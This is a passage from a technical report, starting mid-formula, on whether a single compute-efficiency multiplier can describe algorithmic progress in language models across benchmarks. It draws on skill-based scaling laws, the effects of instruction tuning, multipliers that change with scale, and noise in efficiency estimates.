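log C* = [w₁(S₁ − v₁) + w₂(S₂ − v₂) + w₃(S₃ − v₃)] / (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃).

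The constant a cancels. If there were only one skill, its weight would cancel too, leaving (S₁ − v₁)/u₁, which is the same for every task. With several skills, the weights generally remain, so a model's equivalent compute differs from task to task. Ruan and colleagues therefore refit the conversion for each target task.

Published scores for Llama 2 and CodeLlama give a rough illustration. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 used 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 12.8% and 29.9% on HumanEval, so the log-odds rose by 1.07 with a tenfold increase in compute. CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code, scored 33.5%, which is 1.23 above the smaller Llama 2 in log-odds. At that rate, Llama 2 would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it. CodeLlama used 1.1 × 10²³, so its multiplier is about 11.

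The same calculation for two other benchmarks, after subtracting the guessing rate, and for two other models gives these multipliers relative to Llama 2:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HumanEval | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1,100 | 72 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A multiplier below 1 means that Llama 2 needs less compute than the other model for the same score. CodeLlama 7B beats the largest Llama 2 at programming but trails the smallest on HellaSwag. Its largest multiplier is nearly 300 times its smallest, as expected for a specialised model. The multipliers of phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on synthetic text, are all well above 1, but the largest is almost 200 times the smallest. Its compute figure excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text, which inflates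 all three multipliers by the same factor and so doesn't change the ratios between them.

Llama 3 is the most relevant case for algorithmic progress because it is a general-purpose successor to Llama 2, but its multipliers still differ by a factor of 9. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion. Training used similar amounts of compute, but the smaller model takes much less compute to run. Multipliers based only on training compute make the choice of a smaller model trained on more data look inefficient, so Llama 3's low value on HellaSwag does not mean that its recipe is worse.

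These figures are rough. Each depends on a line through only two Llama 2 scores, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its multipliers could easily be off by a factor of two. An error that large could explain part of the ninefold difference for Llama 3, but not the differences of 200-fold or more.

### Family efficiency as a separate level for each skill

Ruan and colleagues' equations give each model family its own slopes and levels. Most families contain only three to five models, which is too few to estimate both reliably. Different slopes also make the efficiency multiplier between two families depend on scale.

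Sloth, the scaling law of Maia Polo and colleagues, solves both problems by assuming that all families have the same slopes. It also separates compute into model size and training tokens:

skill = family efficiency + b₁ ln(size) + b₂ ln(tokens) + b₃ ln(size) ln(tokens).

Each skill has its own slopes, and each model family has its own efficiency for each skill. The form comes from economics, where similar equations describe how efficiently firms turn labour and capital into output. If b₁ and b₂ are equal and b₃ is zero, only total compute matters. An S-curve then converts a weighted sum of the skills into a benchmark score, with an allowance for guessing.

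Family efficiency includes every difference between training recipes other than model size and the number of training tokens, such as data quality and training after the main run. Because families share the same slopes, one model is enough to estimate a family's efficiency.

The data cover the 12 benchmarks in the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 30 model families, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned models count as separate families. Only 15 of the 30 families have scores on both versions of the leaderboard. With three skills and 53 families, Sloth has 228 parameters, compared with 672 for a model with a separate level for every combination of family and benchmark.

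Cai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Sloth, fitted a similar model to 285 language models from 170 families, again counting tuned versions separately. Their main addition is to treat the family efficiencies as random draws from a normal distribution and estimate how the efficiencies on different skills correlate.

The analysis uses four skills, although the information criterion is lowest at six. The data are therefore compatible with a few more dimensions than four, but the extra ones would be hard to tell apart because three of the six skills are highly correlated with one another.

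### Whether a few skills predict enough

If a few skills describe a family's efficiency completely, we should be able to predict its scores as accurately from those skills as from its separate level on every benchmark. Both teams tested this by predicting the scores of larger models. In the Sloth test, the fit included only the smallest model from the family being predicted. The table shows the average error in percentage points for one of these families, Yi-1.5, on the first leaderboard, and for six large models in the study by Cai and colleagues.

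| Method | What is specific to the family | Yi-1.5 | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Nothing | 11.0 | 14.2 |
| Compute and family | One level per benchmark | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Sloth | Three skill levels | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | Four skill levels | – | 7.1 |

Ignoring the model family is the worst option, because two families with the same training compute can have very different scores if their training recipes differ.

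The evidence on whether three or four skills are enough is mixed. Across the model families they studied, Maia Polo and colleagues found that Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version with separate levels for each benchmark. For Yi-1.5, Sloth also did better than an adaptation of the principal-component method, which had an error of 3.9 points. But in a later comparison by Cai and colleagues, the method with one level per benchmark had the smallest error, even though it required estimating many more parameters.

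One explanation is that part of a family's efficiency is specific to single benchmarks. For example, a developer may have trained on similar questions, or the model may handle a particular answer format well. Separate levels did better than the four skills on MMLU, with an error of 2.6 points against 9.5, but worse on MATH, with 8.2 against 3.4. These differences are only suggestive, because there were six test models and four of them came from two families.

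### How skills respond to model size and training text

Sloth has three skills, which the researchers named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The mathematics tests, GPQA, BBH, MuSR, MMLU and MMLU-Pro load strongly on reasoning. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande load on knowledge, and instruction following depends mainly on IFEval. With four skills, the instruction-following skill can no longer be interpreted that way, and with two, it merges with other skills.

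According to Sloth, reasoning depends mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens. Knowledge rises steeply with both. Instruction following also depends on both, but knowledge varies far more with them than the other two skills do. Differences between training recipes should therefore matter relatively more for reasoning and instruction following.

Cai and colleagues estimated slopes for their four skills that can be used to express family efficiency in units of compute. They scale the efficiencies so that the standard deviation between families is 1 on every skill. The last column below shows how much more compute an average family would need to match a family whose efficiency is one standard deviation higher. The calculation starts from 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens and assumes that both grow by the same factor.

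| Skill | Slope for size | Slope for tokens | Compute multiplier for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning (BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 6 |

For mathematics, multiplying both model size and training tokens by 2.26 adds (0.43 + 0.77) × ln 2.26 = 0.98. The small interaction term brings the gain to 1, and total compute grows by a factor of 2.26² = 5.1.

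The multiplier is higher for instruction following because compute does little to improve it, so making up the same difference takes a lot of compute. It does not mean that the underlying recipes are three times as varied, since all four skills have the same standard deviation by definition. The standard deviation also includes differences between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which count as separate families.

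The two studies disagree on whether size or tokens matters more for a given skill. Both calculated how best to divide a fixed compute budget between the two. For knowledge, Sloth recommends 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens with a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For common sense, which draws on largely the same benchmarks, Cai and colleagues recommend 18 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens with about half that budget. Both answers lie at the edge of the range the researchers allowed.

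The comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 fits the second answer better, since the larger model, trained on fewer tokens, scored higher on HellaSwag. But one pair of models cannot settle the question. For now, multipliers are more reliable between families with similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Newer families often train on many more tokens per parameter, so errors in these slopes can look like efficiency differences between old and new recipes.

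### The effect of instruction tuning on separate skills

Instruction tuning is a useful test case because it changes the training recipe while adding very little compute. In Sloth, Maia Polo and colleagues find that it strongly improves instruction following in all the model families they compared, by much more than the differences they associate with model size and training tokens. Its effect on knowledge is mixed.

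The paper is inconsistent about how tuning affects reasoning. The caption of the figure that compares base and tuned models describes a moderate negative effect, but according to the main text, reasoning can go up or down with no clear rule. The captions for the versions with two and four skills describe a negative effect on mathematical reasoning. The most cautious reading is that some model families lose reasoning ability, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary by family.

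Cai and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Yi-1.5. The chat version was clearly better at following instructions and almost the same on the other three skills. If anything, instruction tuning slightly helped with mathematics, contrary to the captions in the Sloth paper. The tuning data could explain this discrepancy, since some instruction datasets contain many worked solutions and others contain none.

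The scores that Ruan and colleagues published for Llama 2 show how irregular the side effects can be within a single family:

| Benchmark | 7B base | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 45.6% | 44.9% | 52.8% |
| MMLU | 43.8% | 47.1% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 12.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |

The chat versions do better on TruthfulQA at both sizes. On MMLU, the smaller model gains 3 points and the larger one loses 6. A single efficiency value shared by the chat models cannot reproduce this reversal, because it shifts scores at every size in the same direction.

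The gain in instruction following is the best-supported result. It is equivalent to a large increase in compute because that skill improves so slowly with training compute. For mathematics and common sense, the same training can have a multiplier near 1 or slightly below it. Davidson and colleagues also estimated very uneven multipliers for InstructGPT. At least in this case, an average multiplier would not describe any of the skills well.

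### Correlations between family efficiencies

Instruction tuning targets one ability, so its uneven effect may not be typical. Most factor studies cannot show whether, more generally, a recipe that is efficient for one skill tends to be efficient for the others, because their correlations between skills include the effect of compute, which raises every skill at once. Ruan and colleagues define skills as principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction. Sloth allows skills to be correlated, but its correlations combine the effects of compute and family efficiency.

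Cai and colleagues estimate the correlations between the family efficiencies themselves, after removing the effect of size and tokens. Their estimates are the most direct evidence available. They single out three pairs of skills with correlations above 0.5:

- logical and linguistic reasoning with mathematics
- logical and linguistic reasoning with common sense
- common sense with instruction following

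The correlations are reported as moderate to strong, so recipes that are efficient for one skill tend to be efficient for others, and part of the general factor remains when compute is held constant. But a single general efficiency doesn't explain everything, because every correlation would then be 1.

A correlation of 0.5 means that a family's efficiency on one skill explains only a quarter of the variance in its efficiency on the other. Based on the slopes, one standard deviation of efficiency corresponds to a multiplier of about 5 on MATH and 6 on BBH. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio between a family's two multipliers therefore has a standard deviation of 0.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5.6. About a third of families would have a ratio that differs from the usual one by more than this factor. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation would be a factor of 3.

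Random measurement error is probably not the main cause of these differences, because this model estimates the correlations between the underlying efficiencies and has a separate term for noise in individual scores. However, this correction depends on the model's assumptions. If a developer trains on questions similar to those in MATH, the resulting gain looks like mathematical efficiency and lowers the correlation with other skills.

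Errors in the compute figures would instead raise the correlations between efficiencies on different skills. If a family used more compute than its size and token count imply, for instance to generate synthetic data, it will seem unusually efficient on every skill. A family that improves faster with scale than the shared slopes allow will also look efficient on every skill if most of its models are large. The true efficiencies could therefore be less closely related than the estimates suggest.

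The correlations also depend on the choice of skills, because rotating the axes can raise or lower them. Here the anchor benchmarks give the correlations a fairly concrete meaning. MATH and BBH each load on a single skill, so the correlation between those two skills describes how a family's advantage on MATH relates to its advantage on BBH, apart from error. Two alternative sets of anchors gave similar loadings, which suggests that the overall structure does not depend on the particular anchors chosen.

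The sample covers 170 families but gives limited information about them, because it has fewer than two models per family on average. For many families, anything unusual about a single model therefore counts as family efficiency. Dozens of the families are also further-trained versions of Llama 3, so they share most of their training and are not independent examples of different recipes.

The correlations that involve common sense are also less certain, because they depend on just 51 families with scores on both leaderboards. HellaSwag was on the first leaderboard, while MATH, IFEval and BBH were on the second. The correlation between mathematics and logical reasoning is better supported, because the 146 families on the second leaderboard have scores on both tests.

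### Older, open models without an order in time

All three studies require a model's size and number of training tokens to connect its skills to compute, which limits their scaling results to open models. Ruan and colleagues also analysed some closed models, such as GPT-4, but only to connect skills to scores. Nobody has shown that the same slopes and correlations hold for the leading closed models.

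The benchmarks are mostly old and rather narrow. HellaSwag and Winogrande no longer separate strong models well, and MMLU and GSM8K do little to separate weak ones. The leaderboards contain no agentic tasks, on which current models may differ more.

On some tests, scores fall as compute rises, so equivalent compute, the amount needed to match a better recipe, is meaningless. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fall from 47.5% at 70 million parameters to 33.0% at 12 billion. Larger models have learned more of the misconceptions covered by the test.

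The two later studies also assume shared slopes. If newer recipes have steeper slopes, their multipliers grow with scale, and a fixed family efficiency would be correct at only one scale.

The most important limitation for studying algorithmic progress is that the family efficiencies are not ordered in time. The correlations compare all the families in the data, including programming, multilingual and chat models from the same period, and these specialised models make efficiency look uneven across skills. Progress over time could be more even if every developer adopts the same improvements, or less even if the whole industry shifts its attention to one skill, such as mathematics. Finding out would require comparing successive generations of training recipes on each skill, with model size and training tokens held constant.

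## When one multiplier holds for every benchmark

The skill-based scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, Maia Polo and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues imply an exact condition for a new training recipe to have the same efficiency multiplier on every benchmark. The recipe must improve the various skills in the same proportions as additional compute does, so having one dominant factor is not enough. This condition is derived mathematically from their equations, not measured, and is only as reliable as those equations.

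### The multiplier formula

Take two model families, A with the old recipe and B with the new one. Suppose that each skill rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

skill = α + β × log₁₀(C).

The level α is the family's efficiency on that skill, and the slope β is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The levels can differ between the families, but the slopes are the same. With several skills, α and β are lists with one entry per skill. Benchmark j has a list of loadings, λ_j, and λ_j·β means the sum of each loading times the matching slope. An S-curve turns the weighted sum of skills into a score, so the two families tie on benchmark j when

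λ_j·(α_A + β log₁₀ C_A) = λ_j·(α_B + β log₁₀ C_B).

Rearranging gives the logarithm of the multiplier:

log₁₀(C_A / C_B) = λ_j·(α_B − α_A) / (λ_j·β).

The numerator is the gain from the new recipe at fixed compute, and the denominator is the gain from ten times as much compute. The benchmark's difficulty, guessing rate and S-curve shape cancel out, because two models with the same weighted sum get the same score on any such curve. Two benchmarks that differ only in difficulty therefore have the same multiplier, although estimates of it are very noisy when scores are near the floor or ceiling.

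With only one skill, the loading cancels too, so any dispersion must come from measurement error or from a failure of the equations.

With several skills, suppose that the log multiplier has the same value g on every benchmark. Then λ_j·(α_B − α_A − gβ) = 0 for every j. If the benchmarks are varied enough to tell all the skills apart, this is possible only if

α_B − α_A = gβ.

A recipe with a single multiplier thus changes a model's skills exactly as some amount of extra compute would, which can improve some skills more than others. If ten times the compute raises mathematical skill by 1.0 and factual knowledge by 0.5, the recipe must raise mathematical skill by twice as much as factual knowledge.

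The benchmarks need to be varied because tests that combine the skills in the same ratio will give the same multiplier even if the recipe improves the skills in quite different proportions. Getting the same multiplier on ten similar tests is therefore weak evidence that it will hold on an eleventh that needs a different mix of skills.

Suppose a developer starts from 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens and uses ten times the compute, increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor. The slopes that Cai and colleagues estimated imply that, measured in standard deviations between families, mathematics would rise by 1.42, common sense by 1.36, logical reasoning by 1.28 and instruction following by 0.80. A recipe worth a factor of 10 on every benchmark would have to produce these four gains. A recipe that raised all four skills by one standard deviation would have multipliers of about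 5 for mathematics and common sense, 6 for logical reasoning and 16 for instruction following. A family's multipliers could therefore differ across skills even if families' efficiencies on those skills were perfectly correlated.

### Benchmark multipliers as weighted averages

A skill multiplier is the multiplier on a benchmark that draws on that skill alone. Its logarithm is the recipe's gain in the skill divided by the skill's slope. The general formula can be rewritten in terms of these skill multipliers:

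log multiplier on benchmark j = Σ w_jk × (log multiplier of skill k),

where w_jk = λ_jk β_k / (λ_j·β).

The weights add up to 1, so the benchmark's multiplier is a weighted geometric mean of the skill multipliers. Each weight is the share of the benchmark's improvement with compute that comes from gains in that skill. If all loadings and slopes are positive, the benchmark's multiplier lies between the smallest and largest skill multipliers.

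Suppose two skills have slopes of 1.0 and 0.5, and the new recipe raises the skills by 0.5 and 0.75. The skill multipliers are then 10^(0.5/1.0) = 3.2 and 10^(0.75/0.5) = 32.

| Loadings on the two skills | Gain from the new recipe | Gain from ten times the compute | Weights | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 and 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | ⅔ and ⅓ | 6.8 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | ½ and ½ | 10 |

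The third benchmark loads twice as heavily on the second skill as on the first, but the two weights are equal because compute improves the second skill only half as fast. In general, the faster compute improves a skill, the more that skill influences a benchmark's multiplier relative to its loading.

The three benchmark multipliers differ by a factor of 3, while the skill multipliers differ by a factor of 10. Most real benchmarks draw on several skills, so the spread in their multipliers tends to understate how unevenly a recipe improved the skills.

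Suppose a developer gives the old recipe 6.8 times as much compute. The two models tie on the second benchmark but not on the others. If the new model scores 50% on separate tests of the first and second skills, the old-recipe model will score about 58% on the first test and 42% on the second, assuming that guessing doesn't affect the scores.

### Skill multipliers depend on the choice of axes

Rotating the skills changes their multipliers. The two skills in the example can also be described by their average and by a tilt towards the first skill, defined as half the difference between them. The average has a slope of 0.75 and gains 0.625 from the new recipe, so its multiplier is 6.8. The tilt has a slope of 0.25 and falls by 0.125, so its multiplier is 0.32.

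The new recipe looks moderately efficient on one skill and inefficient on the other, but every benchmark's multiplier is unchanged. For instance, the benchmark with loadings of 0.5 and 1 has new loadings of 1.5 on the average and −0.5 on the tilt. Its gain from the recipe is 1.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 1.0, and its gain from ten times the compute is also 1.0, so its multiplier is still 10. That multiplier is larger than both of the new skill multipliers, which is possible because one loading is negative.

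The same holds for any rotation, because rotation doesn't change any predicted score. So, unlike a multiplier on a named benchmark, a claim that a recipe is "worth 30 times the compute on reasoning" depends on how the analyst defined reasoning.

### Why a dominant factor leaves room for dispersion

A general factor can explain nearly all the variance in benchmark scores even if multipliers differ widely between benchmarks. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of training compute has a standard deviation of 1.2 between models, and the logarithm of each model's efficiency varies independently on every benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. If we express each score as the logarithm of the old-recipe compute needed to reach it, the total variance on a benchmark is 1.2² + 0.3² = 1.53. Compute contributes 1.44, so about 94% of the variance is common to all benchmarks.

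Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.94, and with ten benchmarks the first principal component explains about 95% of the variance. Parallel analysis would keep only that component. But for two of these models, the ratio between the multipliers on two benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4. Over all ten benchmarks, the largest multiplier would typically be about 20 times the smallest.

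This is possible because the general factor mostly reflects differences in compute, which span several orders of magnitude. A factor of two in efficiency is small beside that range, but it makes a large difference to the cost of training a model. The exact spread in compute matters little. The range among the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.95, which would still make 91% of the variance common.

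Compute would have to explain about 99.8% of the variance in scores for the ratio between two benchmarks' multipliers to have a standard deviation of only 0.1 orders of magnitude. None of the factor studies found a general factor that explained that much. Their lower shares do not show that multipliers differ, because random error in the scores also reduces the share.

The gain from a new recipe can also point in a different direction from the dominant factor. More compute moves a model's skills in the direction β, and because compute varies so much across models, the first component largely follows β. For a single multiplier to hold on every benchmark, the recipe's gain, α_B − α_A, must also point along β. An analysis of many models that differ mainly in compute provides little information about the direction of any particular improvement.

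### Better architectures and better data

As compute grows, each recipe traces a path through the space of skills. If the old and new recipes follow the same path, every model trained with the new recipe matches some model trained with the old one, and one multiplier applies to all benchmarks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this in *LLMs on the Line*, using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training).

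They used prediction error, or loss, instead of percentage scores. For each recipe, they plotted average loss on general text against average loss on nine question-answering tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two versions of ARC. The points for each recipe form a smooth curve. If two recipes share a curve, models with the same loss on general text also have the same average loss on the tests, so the same amount of extra compute closes the gap between the recipes on both.

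Switching from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different design, barely moved the curve. Changing the model size or the training algorithm's settings had little or no effect, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, made only a minor difference. But changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one collection, The Pile, moved it slightly.

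Better architectures therefore seem to nearly satisfy the single-multiplier condition, while better data often does not, which makes sense because the training text determines which subjects a model can learn about. The evidence is limited because the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained from scratch had only about 420 million parameters, and the tests did not cover programming. Also, two curves that look almost identical on a graph can differ enough to produce noticeably different multipliers.

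Data may be responsible for most of the progress in the main training run. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models with different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. (The joint improvement was smaller than their product, at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.)

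These multipliers are for OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Patel and Han expect very different numbers for coding or problem-solving, where other ways of selecting data would probably work better. The Pile may be an example. It is newer than OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, and includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, but models trained on it did worse on OLMES. Patel and Han explain that much of this material may not help with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English text. The same collection could have a multiplier below 1 on OLMES and above 1 on a programming test, though they did not check this.

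Even changing the balance between model size and training text can break the condition. Suppose a developer cuts a model from 1 billion parameters to 500 million and doubles its training text from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, which leaves total compute the same. With the slopes from Cai and colleagues, this change has a multiplier of about 1.4 on mathematics and 0.6 on common sense. It is uncertain which skills benefit more, because the slopes in Sloth favour more text for common-sense tests, but the multiplier differs between skills under either set of slopes.

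### Skills that compute barely improves

A skill multiplier becomes very large when the skill's slope is close to zero. If a recipe raises a skill by 0.5 and ten times the compute raises it by 0.1, the multiplier is 10^(0.5/0.1) = 100,000. With a slope of 0.05, it is 10 billion. If the slope is zero, the old recipe can't match the new one with any amount of compute, and the multiplier is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it is also undefined when an old algorithm stops improving before it reaches the target. Among the skills researchers have measured, instruction following has the slope closest to zero, which partly explains InstructGPT's multiplier of over 3,900.

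A benchmark can still have a moderate multiplier if it also draws on a skill that compute improves. Suppose a benchmark loads equally on two skills with slopes of 1.0 and 0.1, and a recipe raises each skill by 0.5. The second skill's multiplier is 100,000, but the benchmark's is 10^(1.0/1.1), or about 8. If the second slope falls to zero, that skill's multiplier is undefined, but the benchmark's is 10. The first form of the formula still works here, while the weighted average fails because it multiplies zero by infinity.

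An error of a given size in the slope also changes the multiplier more when the slope is shallow, because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. For logical reasoning, Cai and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.45 for training tokens, with a standard error of 0.15. If the true slope is one standard error lower and everything else stays the same, a family one standard deviation above average has a multiplier of 8 instead of 6.

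### Multipliers that change with scale

If the two recipes have different slopes and C is the old recipe's compute, the formula becomes

log₁₀(multiplier on j) = [λ_j·(α_B − α_A) + λ_j·(β_B − β_A) × log₁₀(C)] / (λ_j·β_B).

With one skill, the multiplier is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − β_A/β_B. It is still the same on every benchmark at any given scale, but it grows with compute if the new recipe has the steeper slope.

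With several skills, unequal changes in the slopes can make the dispersion grow with compute. In the two-skill example, suppose the new recipe also raises the second slope from 0.5 to 0.6, and measure compute relative to some starting scale. On a benchmark that draws only on the second skill, the multiplier is 18 at the starting scale and 38 with a hundred times the compute. On one that draws only on the first skill, it is 3.2 at both scales.

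*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most detailed study of scale dependence. To compare Transformers with LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the remaining loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is compute. The multiplier should therefore grow as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. This agrees with their two direct measurements, in which the multiplier rose from 7.9 to 29 as the LSTM's compute increased about a hundredfold.

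The multiplier for most later improvements depended little on compute. Reverting four refinements of the Transformer, including its normalisation and its way of encoding word positions, changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Their combined multiplier would grow by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

Extrapolating the curves gives much larger multipliers at the scales developers use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a multiplier of about 77 for the switch from LSTM to Transformer at 2017 compute levels, and 3,360 for all the improvements they considered at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, both scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress could be a factor of only 20.

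The larger figures are very uncertain. If performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays as measured, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller reduces the total from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, since the scale dependence could itself change with scale. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew within the experiments is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that advantage in 2023.

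Other improvements may become more or less valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant multiplier of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate multipliers of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the advantage grows with compute. Data filtering may become less valuable with scale. Forethought also cites a paper that found filtering helpful for small training runs but worse than no filtering when there is enough compute.

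When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. But it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, because the paper assumes that this multiplier is constant.

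Public benchmark scores provide little evidence on these slopes. Ho and colleagues could not analyse scale dependence because their starting models did not span several orders of magnitude in compute. Cai and colleagues leave slopes that differ between families to future work. They suggest that base models and their further-trained versions may benefit differently from more parameters or text.

Different slopes can produce different multipliers across benchmarks even if they all measure the same skill. Scores near the floor or ceiling contain little information, so the multiplier for an easy benchmark comes mainly from small models and the multiplier for a hard one from large models. Suppose the old recipe needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach the middle of the easy benchmark's S-curve and 10²² FLOP for the hard one. If the multiplier grows as C^0.28, it will be about 7 times as large on the hard benchmark.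 Analysts need to compare benchmarks at the same compute to avoid mistaking this for a difference between skills.

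## Whether the measured spread in efficiency gains is real

Suppose a new training recipe has a multiplier of 5 on a science benchmark and 20 on a mathematics benchmark. Either number may be a bad estimate. The mathematics benchmark may have a quirk that favours the new recipe, such as questions that leaked into the recipe's training text. Or the recipe may really have improved mathematics more than science, in which case it should also have high multipliers on other mathematics benchmarks.

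### What each source looks like in a score matrix

The logarithm of a recipe's multiplier on one benchmark is a sum of four terms:

log multiplier = shared gain + skill difference + benchmark quirk + estimation error.

The shared gain is the same on every benchmark, so all the dispersion comes from the other three terms. Further testing can tell them apart:

| Source of the gap | Testing the same models again | Using another benchmark of the same skill | Training more models with the two recipes |
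|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Gap changes at random | Gap changes at random | Gap changes at random |
| Quirk of one benchmark | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap usually remains |
| Difference between skills | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |

With at least two benchmarks per skill, an analyst can also estimate the size of the skill differences by subtracting each recipe's average log multiplier and measuring how strongly the remainders correlate between benchmarks of the same skill. Suppose the remainders have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and correlate at 0.4 within a skill. Skill differences then contribute 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10 of the total variance of 0.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 2. Quirks and errors contribute the other 0.15, and separating them requires repeated tests.

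Errors in a model's training compute and in a benchmark's slope behave differently from random noise. An error in training compute changes the model's multiplier by the same factor on every benchmark, so it causes dispersion only when the benchmarks cover different models. An error in a benchmark's slope affects every recipe measured on that benchmark. If the estimated slope is too shallow, all large advances look even larger there, which is easy to mistake for a skill that has improved especially fast.

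### The spread on a single capability scale

Measuring progress repeatedly on a single scale shows how much spread can arise without any difference in skill. Ho and colleagues did this as a check on their main results, dividing their capability scale into ten overlapping bands. For each band, they took the first model to reach it and each later model that set a new record for low training compute. A line through these models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed for that level of capability.

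The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Their standard deviation is 0.83 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 7. This spread is as large as many of the gaps between benchmarks that seem to justify using several multipliers.

Most of this spread looks like noise. The compute required falls by a factor of 3 a year in the band from 0.9 to 1.2, 400 in the band from 1.2 to 1.5, and 10 in the band from 1.4 to 1.7. The real rate of progress is unlikely to vary that much between neighbouring bands. Each band contains only 6 to 12 models, and the line passes through only those that set a record. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the reduction would be a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

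The bands do not completely rule out differences in skill. The scale combines many benchmarks, and older, easier tests mostly determine where weak models fall on it, while newer tests mostly determine where strong models fall. Some of the spread could therefore come from differences in what the tests measure, or from a real change in the rate of progress with scale.

Ho and colleagues also reversed the calculation and measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed level of compute. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of 0.4. At their average slope, the median corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 11 times a year, which agrees well with the other method. But the lowest and highest results correspond to gains of less than 2 times and more than 10,000 times a year.

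Ho and colleagues' main method uses all the models together and is more stable, but it depends heavily on the slope, which is how much capability rises with compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.41 units of capability in the first Llama family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. With these slopes, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability is 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold respectively. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. The choice of family therefore changes the result by up to fivefold, even though the capability scores are the same. A study that estimates a separate slope for each benchmark runs this risk with every slope it estimates.

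A similar analysis from December 2025 used Artificial Analysis's index instead of Ho and colleagues' scale. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 review, its median estimate was a 16-fold efficiency gain per year, but the slope at one capability level implied a gain of about 30,000-fold. A weighted average of the same slopes gives nearly 60-fold per year, so the choice between median and weighted average changes the result almost fourfold.

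Including error bars, the estimates from the pre-training studies in the review range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, but the central estimates are mostly between 3 and 20. The full range therefore reflects the imprecision of the studies more than differences between them, and it does not compare skills. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, estimates total software progress at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

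Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism of one of Ho's earlier papers. That paper assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others. Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, a gain of 3 times a year would shrink to about 1.13 times.

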